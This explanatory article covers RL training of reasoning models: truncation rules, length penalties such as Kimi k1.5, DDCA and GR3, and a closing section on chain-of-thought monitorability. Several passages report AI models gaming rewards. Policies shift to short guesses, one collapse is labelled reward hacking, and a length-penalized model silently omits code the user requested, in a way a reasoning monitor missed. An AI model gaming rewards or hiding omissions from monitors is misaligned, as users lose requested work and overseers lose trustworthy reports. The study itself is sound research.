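He and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown using DAPO with filtering, with soft punishment, or without either. Neither rule was effective. Filtering produced the longest responses and soft punishment the shortest, and He and colleagues think the short responses limited how much the policy explored. Changing how the loss was averaged helped more, and accuracy reached 91.3% with VL Norm and neither rule.

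Their soft punishment, however, covered a much larger share of the allowed length than DAPO's. The penalty grew over 2,048 tokens, and the limit appears to have been 3,072, so the penalty would have started at 1,024 tokens and covered two-thirds of the allowed length, compared with a fifth in DAPO. The experiment is a good reason to check a penalty range against the limit before copying it, but it is weaker evidence about a narrow penalty.

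Du and colleagues found that soft punishment worked about as well as scoring overlong responses as wrong, and chose to score them as wrong because it is simpler. In the group of 16, the two methods differ more in the strength of the pressure they apply than in its kind.

### Interrupting the reasoning

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* uses interruptions in its recommended recipe, ScaleRL. Partway through a long chain of thought, the program inserts a sentence that begins "Okay, time is up" and tells the model to give a final answer. The interruption comes at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, so that the model learns to cope with different budgets. The model then has about 2,000 tokens to write its solution.

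Interrupting an overlong response gives the verifier an answer to check. If the reasoning has nearly reached the correct answer, the model can often state it and earn the full reward. The other options treat a nearly complete derivation the same as an endless loop.

The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours with a DAPO-style penalty instead of interruptions. The penalty rose from 0 for responses of 12,000 tokens to 1 for responses of 14,000. This change did not improve performance. The estimated accuracy ceilings for this run and the other variants were all within the team's 0.02 margin of error. So the experiment gives no reason to prefer a penalty to interruptions, but it doesn't show that interruptions raise the accuracy a model can eventually reach.

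The penalty also differed from DAPO's by applying only to correct responses. A right answer at 14,000 tokens scored 0 instead of 1, while a wrong answer scored −1 at any length. This removes a side effect of soft punishment, which can give a quick wrong guess a positive advantage when other responses are truncated. In the earlier group with one right response, one quick wrong guess and 14 truncated responses, the guess would get an advantage of −0.26 instead of +1.00.

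When a response is interrupted on a question with four options, the model can guess and earn the full reward even if 10,000 tokens of reasoning have brought it no closer to the answer. Teams that interrupt responses therefore have a further reason to filter out guessable questions.

Interruptions also complicate comparisons between models. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) tested small Qwen3 models with a cap of 2,048 tokens and added an answer marker to any reasoning that reached the cap. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, the smallest model reached the cap in 41.9% of responses when trained with the paper's own method, compared with 35.5% when trained with a version of GRPO. As the paper acknowledges, a difference in scores could come from the quality of the answers or from how often the cap cut the reasoning short.

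A model trained with interruptions gets little practice in stopping by itself and may depend on them. The method therefore suits products that interrupt the model at a thinking budget, as in training, better than products that never interrupt it.

### Truncation as a warning sign

The ScaleRL team also tracked how often responses hit the length limit across its experiments. When 10% to 15% did, training typically became unstable, and performance fell and did not recover without intervention. In the stable runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. With a much larger model it stayed below 2%, perhaps because larger models follow the instruction to stop more reliably.

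Truncation could be a symptom of instability rather than its cause, since a policy that is breaking down may write endless text. The paper attributes the instability to truncated responses reducing the effective batch size. It excludes these responses when calculating that size, so the recipe apparently masks any that still run over after an interruption. Consistent with this explanation, runs with larger batches stayed stable at truncation rates of up to about 7%.

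The truncation rate alone is a poor guide, because a high rate that is falling is less worrying than a moderate one that keeps rising. The Skywork run started with about 40% of its responses truncated, but the rate fell sharply over the first 100 steps.

### What separates the cases

Much of the disagreement is about whether the truncated responses would have succeeded with more tokens. Scoring them as failures penalizes good responses if most would have succeeded, while masking them leaves bad responses unpenalized if most would still have failed.

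Whether a truncated response would have finished with more tokens depends on the limit. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) measured one fine-tuned model at several limits before training it further. About half of its responses reached 3,072 tokens, but only about a fifth reached 8,192, so roughly three in five of the responses that a 3,072-token limit would have cut off finished by 8,192. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested models based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at higher limits of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. It found similar truncation rates at both, so most responses that ran past the lower limit also ran past the higher one.

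This fits the results for filtering, which looked useful at 8,000 tokens in two studies and useless or harmful at 32,000 and above. It also explains why the token limit alone is not enough to decide whether to filter. A limit of 8,000 was tight for the Skywork team's model, which typically wrote 12,500 tokens on hard questions, but generous for the model in *rStar2-Agent*, whose responses began at 1,000.

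The starting model seems to matter mainly because it affects whether overlong responses are sound work cut short or failures to stop. Models already tuned for reasoning write long responses from the first step, so a low limit cuts off a lot of sound work. Models without that tuning usually start with short responses, and their overlong responses have often failed to stop. The mix can change during training, as *Tricks or Traps?* found when repetition increased in the tuned model.

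A team can also reduce truncation before reinforcement learning starts. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* removed solutions longer than 16,000 tokens from the examples its model learned to imitate, in order to save computation later. Accuracy on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, also rose from 78.3% to 82.5%, while results on a second benchmark hardly changed. kalomaze recommends training on shorter examples first as an alternative to masking.

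Research projects from 2026 use different rules. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave no reward to responses truncated at its limit of 3,072 tokens. About a tenth of responses were truncated at first, and fewer later. *ReSPO* and *ReToolSQL* use gradual penalties. These experiments are fairly small, so they are weak evidence of what the largest developers do.

### A procedure for choosing

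No study has tested a complete procedure, but the evidence supports the following steps:

1. Decide how many tokens the model will have in use. If the training limit is the same, keep truncated responses as failures. Users will get no answer from such a response, so a failing score is accurate.
2. If users will have more tokens, take about 200 truncated responses from the current policy and let the model continue each one up to the higher limit. Count how many finish and how many are right.
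3. If few of them end in a right answer, keep truncated responses as failures. If truncation continues to rise, add a gradual penalty over a narrow range.
4. If many end in a right answer, raise the training limit if possible.
5. If a higher limit costs too much, use interruptions where answers are hard to guess and the model reliably responds to them. Otherwise, start with the low limit, keep truncated responses as failures and raise the limit later, as the Skywork team did.
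6. Use masking only for a limited period, and compute the advantages before applying the mask. Repeat the test in step 2 regularly, since the mask loses its justification once most truncated responses would fail anyway.

Raising the length limit can bring large gains. Du and colleagues trained the same model with several limits. Its AIME 2025 score was 70.9% before training, 73.5% after training with a 32,000-token limit, 79.9% with 64,000 and 82.8% with 128,000. To speed up training, they generate long responses in segments, so that finished responses can enter training while the others continue in the next step. With a 64,000-token limit, using four segments made each step about twice as fast.

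People should read some of the truncated responses in step 2, because automatic checks for repetition can mislead. Shang and colleagues used a detector of repeated word sequences to make repetitive correct responses less likely to enter training. This hurt both response length and reasoning scores, because the detector had flagged useful behaviour, such as making two similar tool calls with different inputs to verify a result.

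### What to log

Truncation can distort an accuracy curve much as missing boxes can. The Skywork report splits training accuracy into the share of responses that finish and the accuracy of those that do. If the share that finish rises from 60% to 90% while their accuracy falls from 50% to 45%, overall accuracy still rises from 30% to 40.5%. The lower accuracy among finished responses need not mean weaker reasoning, because responses to harder questions may now be finishing too.

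A team should therefore log:

- the share of responses that hit the limit, overall and for each question
- the accuracy of all responses, and of finished responses separately
- the share of all responses that end in repetition
- the number of responses that contribute to each update after masking
- the number of interrupted responses and their accuracy
- test accuracy at the limit that users will have, with every truncated response counted as wrong

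The risk with masking is that accuracy among finished responses rises while truncation increases and overall accuracy falls, as in the Skywork experiment. A team that plotted only the accuracy of finished responses could wrongly conclude that the run was going well.

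## Putting a price on length before the limit is reached

DAPO's soft overlong punishment starts at 16,384 tokens, so correct answers of 2,000 and 16,000 tokens earn the same reward. Developers who pay for every token may prefer the shorter answer, and so may users who have to wait for the response. Some teams therefore penalize length at all lengths. This makes most sense when the model already solves most of the problems the team cares about, and is riskier while accuracy on hard problems still rises with length.

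### Kimi k1.5's length reward

The Kimi team saw responses grow much longer during reinforcement learning. The extra reasoning improved performance, but it was costly in training and in use, and people often don't want it. The team added a length reward that compares the responses to one question. For response i, it computes

λᵢ = 0.5 − (lenᵢ − min_len) / (max_len − min_len)

where min_len and max_len are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A right response gets λ. A wrong one gets λ or 0, whichever is lower. The team multiplies this by a weight and adds it to the ordinary reward of 1 or 0. For responses of three lengths, the length reward is:

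| Length in tokens | Right response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A wrong response gets no bonus for being short. If it did, the policy could get the bonus by guessing immediately instead of solving the problem, since such a guess would usually be the shortest response in its group.

The rule doesn't remove the incentive completely, because the update compares each response with its group. If all three responses in the table are wrong, their average length reward is −0.17, and the two shorter ones are 0.17 above it. The algorithm in *Kimi k1.5* subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small weight on the length reward keeps this advantage small. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which would give the two shorter responses an advantage of +0.71 at any weight.

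The formula also does not account for how large the differences in length are. Responses of 2,000, 2,010 and 2,020 tokens get the same length rewards as those in the table, so a policy that is already concise is still pushed just as strongly to shorten its responses.

The Kimi team found in preliminary experiments that the penalty could slow training early on, so they first trained without it and then applied it at a constant strength. A likely reason, given by Yuan, Xie and colleagues in *Shorten After You're Right*, is that a naive length penalty can suppress exploration and destabilize training. Their own penalty applies only to correct responses.

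### How wrong answers dilute the length baseline

A simpler reward gives a correct response 1 − γ × length and an incorrect one 0, where γ is the penalty per token. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, found a flaw in combining this reward with a group average.

Suppose n of the G responses in a group are right, with an average length of L. Their rewards add up to n(1 − γL) and the wrong ones add nothing, so the group's mean is (n/G)(1 − γL). Subtracting that mean from the reward of a right response of length ℓ gives

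(1 − n/G) − γ(ℓ − (n/G)L)

The first part is what the response would get without a length penalty, and the second part is the penalty. A fair comparison would penalize a correct response for each token beyond L, the average length of the other correct responses. The formula penalizes it for each token beyond (n/G)L, which is less than L whenever some responses are wrong.

For example, a group of 16 responses might include four right ones, with 3,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 18,000 tokens, so L is 8,000. The diluted baseline is a quarter of that, or 2,000. The longest right response is 16,000 tokens over that baseline, so at 1/20,000 per token its penalty is 0.80. Without the penalty it would have been 0.75 above the mean, so it ends up at −0.05, and the update discourages one of only four right responses. With a baseline of 8,000, the penalty would have been 0.50 and the response would have ended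 up at +0.25.

Peng and colleagues leave GRPO's standard deviation out of this derivation. Dividing by it would restore some of the advantage that typical correct responses lose, but it can't turn a negative advantage positive.

They also object to using the same γ for every question. Hard questions need longer reasoning, so correct answers to them receive a larger penalty, while a γ low enough for hard questions does little to discourage padding on easy ones.

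Their remedy, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), scores correctness and length separately:

1. The correctness advantage is the response's reward of 1 or 0 minus the average reward of the other responses.
2. For right responses only, the program measures how many standard deviations each length lies from their average. An S-shaped function turns this into a number between 0 and 1.
3. The length advantage is that number minus its average over the other right responses, multiplied by the share of the group that is right.
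4. The program multiplies the length advantage by a strength β and subtracts it from the correctness advantage.

With β at 0.2, the 18,000-token response in the example gets 0.80 − 0.02, or +0.78. Length matters little here because only a quarter of the group's responses are correct.

Peng and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models on 2,470 competition questions. The table gives average accuracy and average tokens per response on GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025.

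| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0%, 6,612 | 72.5%, 4,522 |
| No price on length | 68.1%, 6,061 | 72.5%, 4,182 |
| Plain length penalty | 64.6%, 4,747 | 68.3%, 2,981 |
| DDCA | 68.5%, 4,908 | 72.2%, 3,095 |

DDCA saved nearly as many tokens as the plain penalty with almost no loss of accuracy. The evidence that dilution caused the plain penalty's losses is weaker, because dilution should reduce accuracy most on hard questions, but the plain penalty reduced it most on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark. There it cut DeepScaleR's responses from 1,700 tokens to 224 and its accuracy from 86.9% to 77.2%.

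Tests of DDCA's components on the DeepSeek model support the same conclusion. Removing the difficulty scaling lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 26.5% to 21.9%. Including wrong responses in the length baseline lowered it only to 25.4%, a difference that could be due to chance on 30 questions. That change also lengthened responses from 9,616 tokens to 11,111, whereas an excessive length penalty should have shortened them. The algebra of the diluted baseline is sound, but in this experiment reducing the length penalty on hard questions seems to have mattered more for accuracy than keeping wrong responses out of the baseline.

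### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, whose chat results came up in connection with reward models, proposes Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3). It multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

new reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length of the group)

With α at 0.33, the paper's setting for mathematics, responses of 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens keep 90%, 75% and 65% of their reward. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so if rewards are only 1 or 0, the penalty affects only right answers. The multiplication matters more when a reward model gives graded scores. Shortening a response from 10,000 tokens to 2,000 adds about 0.23 to its reward if it scores 0.9, but only about 0.03 if it scores 0.1. With an additive penalty, both would gain the same amount.

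Under GR3, wrong answers can still lower the group's mean length, but the length factor never reaches zero, so the penalty stays limited. If the 16 responses in the earlier example average 8,000 tokens, the correct 18,000-token answer scores 0.57 against a mean score of 0.19, so the update still makes it more likely.

To set α, the team does a short calibration run and picks the largest value at which a correct response of average length almost never scores below the group's mean reward. A correct response that is longer than average can still score below the mean, and when nearly every response is correct, some correct responses must do so, however small α is.

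The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with plain GRPO and with GR3. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4%, 13,213 | 39.4%, 14,032 | 92.1%, 3,994 |
| GRPO | 57.1%, 11,079 | 44.7%, 12,540 | 92.1%, 5,006 |
| GR3 | 60.1%, 7,923 | 46.9%, 8,582 | 94.0%, 1,764 |

On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GR3 used about a third fewer tokens than GRPO and scored slightly lower, 41.6 against 42.4. The paper suggests that shorter responses improve accuracy by concentrating the training signal on the steps that matter. Truncation could also have contributed, since training cut responses off at 16,384 tokens and shorter ones finish more often.

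A comparison on the 1.5-billion-parameter model shows two opposite ways for a price on length to go wrong. All scores are from step 800.

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no price | 41.0%, 12,885 | 87.2%, 5,788 |
| Cut-off at about 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 | 86.5%, 1,438 |
| Standardized length, weak penalty | 41.4%, 9,544 | 76.0%, 1,349 |
| Standardized length, stronger penalty | 41.3%, 10,412 | 60.5%, 1,265 |
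| GR3 | 44.0%, 8,760 | 88.7%, 2,405 |

The cut-off hurt performance on the hard benchmark, which needs longer responses. The standardized penalty from *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) hurt performance on the easier benchmark but did not affect the hard one. It measures each correct response's length in standard deviations from the average for that question. On an easy question, the responses have nearly the same length, so the standard deviation is tiny and a few extra words can bring almost the full penalty. One model trained this way was asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. It wrote a single line of muddled trigonometry and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

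GR3 divides by the average length, which doesn't shrink towards zero as the policy becomes consistent. DDCA divides by a standard deviation, and its scaling has the strongest effect on easy questions, so it could in principle fail in the same way. But DeepScaleR's score on GSM8K stayed at 86.9% under DDCA.

Kimi k1.5's reward has the same weakness because it divides by the range of lengths. The GR3 team also tested this reward, and training collapsed, which they attribute to adding a length term that doesn't depend on correctness. The Kimi team trained a strong model with it, but they used no length penalty in the first phase and didn't divide by the standard deviation. The collapse suggests that copying the formula into GRPO unchanged is risky.

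In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a right answer 1 plus a bonus that shrinks as the response gets longer, such as 4 divided by the square root of the token count. The bonus doesn't depend on the lengths of other responses in the group. Shortening a response from 600 tokens to 300 raises its reward by 0.07, but shortening one from 10,000 to 7,000 raises it by less than 0.01. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Its GSM8K responses shrank from 1,629 tokens to 218, and accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. On AIME 2024, length fell from 12,816 tokens to 9,056 and accuracy hardly changed.

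### The length at which accuracy peaks

Is there a best length to aim for? *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota) trained many policies that differed only in how they controlled length. The starting models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. Training followed DAPO, with dynamic sampling and DAPO's mathematics questions but without its overlong rules, and with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. On the DeepSeek model, the team compared five methods:

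- GRPO's averaging, with no price on length
- DAPO's averaging, with no price on length
- Arora and Zanette's standardized penalty on right answers
- ALP, which charges every response per token, and charges more on questions that the policy often gets right
- DRPO, which gives shorter right responses more weight but never discourages a right response for its length

The two Qwen3 models were trained only with DAPO's averaging and ALP. Varying the strength of each penalty produced policies with a wide range of average response lengths.

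In many of the settings, accuracy rose with response length up to an intermediate length, then levelled off or fell. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the best ALP policy scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the policy with no length penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. With the DeepSeek model, accuracy also peaked at an intermediate length on all four mathematics benchmarks and on programming tests. The pattern held when the team compared runs at equal training time and when it doubled the token limit at test time.

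There were exceptions. On AIME 2025, the hardest benchmark, both Qwen3 models kept improving as responses got longer, up to the longest tested. Qwen3-1.7B did about as well without a length penalty as with the best one.

To see how responses fail, the team sampled many responses to each question and looked at the most common answer. When responses were too short, the answers varied widely and the most common one was often wrong. When responses were too long, the most common answer was right on more questions than at any other length, but more individual samples differed from it.

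An invented example with two questions shows how accuracy can fall while the most common answer improves. A policy with medium-length responses gets the first question right 90% of the time and the second 30% of the time, but it gives a particular wrong answer to the second more often than the right one. Its accuracy is 60%, and its most common answer is right on one question. A policy with longer responses gets each question right 55% of the time, so its accuracy is lower, but its most common answer is right on both. A team that samples many responses and uses the most common answer can therefore allow longer responses than a team that shows users a single response.

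In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) labelled the points where Qwen3-8B retracted or redid a step in 6,000 responses to AIME questions. Early, isolated corrections were common in right responses, while wrong responses had more clusters of reversals, which came later. In the last twentieth of responses to AIME 2024 questions, clear reversals made up 4% to 5% of the steps when the answer was right and 21% to 25% when it was wrong. A per-token penalty penalizes an early correction that saves the solution at the same rate as a late one that leads nowhere.

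Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, target only the text after the answer. Their program finds the first sentence at which a verifier can extract the right answer, then looks from there for a point where the policy can stop and still give that answer. It adds a copy of the response that stops at this point and ranks it above the original. The original's tokens up to that point stay out of the loss, so the update doesn't penalize the reasoning that led to the answer. They report shorter reasoning with no loss of performance in mathematics, science and programming. On guessable questions, though, the first appearance of the right answer may be a guess, and the program may cut the reasoning that would have confirmed it.

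### How a price on length brings guessing back

A guess is almost always shorter than an attempt, so any price on length favours it. Whether that is enough to make guessing pay depends on the rule. Suppose a blind guess takes 100 tokens and is right 25% of the time, and a full attempt takes 8,000 tokens and is right 60% of the time. The average rewards are:

| Rule | Guess | Full attempt | Favours |
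|---|---|---|---|
| No price on length | 0.25 | 0.60 | attempt |
| 1/20,000 per token, all responses | 0.25 | 0.20 | guess |
| 1/20,000 per token, right responses only | 0.25 | 0.36 | attempt |
| Kimi k1.5, weight 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.35 | attempt |
| Kimi k1.5, weight 1 | 0.38 | 0.10 | guess |
| GR3, half the group guesses | 0.25 | 0.36 | attempt |
| GR3, nine in ten guess | 0.24 | 0.15 | guess |

If every response is penalized for length, guessing scores higher than attempting the problem whenever it lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the average reward for accuracy. Here the attempt is right 35 percentage points more often, which adds 0.35 to its average score, but its length penalty is 0.395 larger. Choosing questions with unguessable answers doesn't solve this. If attempts at a harder question succeed 30% of the time, they average 0.30 − 0.40, or −0.10, and an immediate answer with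 no chance of being right scores higher. Penalizing only correct responses removes that problem, because an answer that can't be right then scores zero.

The GR3 rows show a different risk. GR3's factor depends on the group's average length. As guesses become more common, that average falls, so a full attempt is longer relative to it and loses more of its reward. In this example, guessing brings more reward than a full attempt once fewer than about 22% of the responses are full attempts. GR3 would therefore discourage guessing on this question at first, but it could speed up its spread if something else made it more common.

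Experiments have measured how much accuracy falls under strong length penalties, but none of them separates guesses from other short wrong answers. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports one of the clearest drops. Llama-3.2-1B was trained with GRPO on a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus 0.005 per token whether the answer was right or wrong. After 50 steps, its average response on GSM8K had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still rose, from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209.

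The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that predicts users' queries, describes the ambiguity behind such results. A response may be short because the request was easy to interpret, or because the model ignored the input and fell back on a common query. A length penalty treats both the same. In that project, continued pressure to shorten responses removed the reasoning faster than the model could learn to base its queries on the input.

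On questions with two options, a model may need little pressure to shorten its responses. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a Qwen3 model was trained with DAPO to pick the better of two research ideas, with a reward for the answer and the format. Near step 24,000, its responses suddenly grew very long and the reward dropped. The responses then shrank to 9 tokens and stayed there, and the reward returned to about its earlier level. The paper calls this reward hacking. The recovery suggests that the written reasoning had added little to accuracy, so the model may have learned to judge the ideas directly instead of guessing blindly.

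A length penalty can help on such tasks. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) added one to training on a yes-or-no question about stories, and both performance and efficiency improved. The penalty was half the fraction of the length limit that a response used. If a right answer earned 1, a response that used a quarter of the limit lost 0.125, so reasoning had to raise accuracy by only about 12 percentage points to outweigh the penalty.

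Penalizing only right answers seems safer in practice, as it does in the table. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that earlier work found such penalties more stable, but calls the reason an open question. Models trained with them can still take shortcuts, though. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a co-author trained Qwen3-4B with such a penalty and tested it before and after on counting the spelling errors in a 2,500-token text that contained one. Before training, the model checked every word and was right 94% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 84% after training, and in half of the failures it had checked the text paragraph by paragraph and found no errors. When the prompt told it to work step by step, it went back to checking words.

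A team can check for this trade-off by comparing the policy's accuracy with and without reasoning at every checkpoint, as in the test for guessable questions. If the gap closes because accuracy with reasoning is falling, the length penalty is too large.

### Whether shorter reasoning is harder to monitor

Developers and safety researchers read the chain of thought, or have another model read it, to catch misbehaviour that the final answer doesn't reveal. A length penalty could train the policy to leave out reasoning that a monitor needs to catch it. OpenAI's *monitoring monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect reasoning to become less monitorable over time, though this is a prediction rather than a measured result.

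The experiments have conflicting results, partly because they measure different things. Many test faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reveals what led to the answer. A researcher adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor prefers option B. If the model switches to B, faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

According to Feron and a co-author, Arora and Zanette found that length penalties reduced faithfulness, which they measured by searching the reasoning for words such as "professor". Feron and the co-author studied the same trained models but had a language model judge whether the reasoning said that the answer depended on the hint. By that measure, faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty. It also rose in the Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B models that they trained themselves.

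The most likely explanation, that shorter responses are more faithful in any model and training made them more common, accounted for only about 41% of the increase in their strongest run. They have no convincing explanation for the rest. Moving the hint within the prompt also changed the results a good deal, so neither finding is very secure.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (October 2026) compared three ways of shortening reasoning in one training setup: a hard cut-off, a target length stated in the prompt, and Kimi k1.5's reward. It concludes that such training does not always harm faithfulness or monitorability. Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful, because a model can mention a hint, which may be enough to alert a monitor, without admitting that it relied on the hint.

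Long reasoning can also make monitoring harder. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study by Arike and colleagues in which wordy reasoning made weaker models worse at overseeing stronger ones. Developers often use a smaller model as the monitor because it is cheaper, so cutting padding could improve oversight.

The tests with hints cover only one kind of omission. Feron and the co-author also had their models move one method out of a Python class and return the complete code. On two of the tasks, the model with the strongest length penalty often stopped after passing the method's old position, omitting the rest of the class. When the team reordered the methods so that a later one needed changing, the model wrote them all. It had skipped only code that it would have copied unchanged, but the user had asked for the full code. Its reasoning never mentioned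 leaving code out, and a language model that read the reasoning could not detect the omission. Checking the output against the request would have revealed it.
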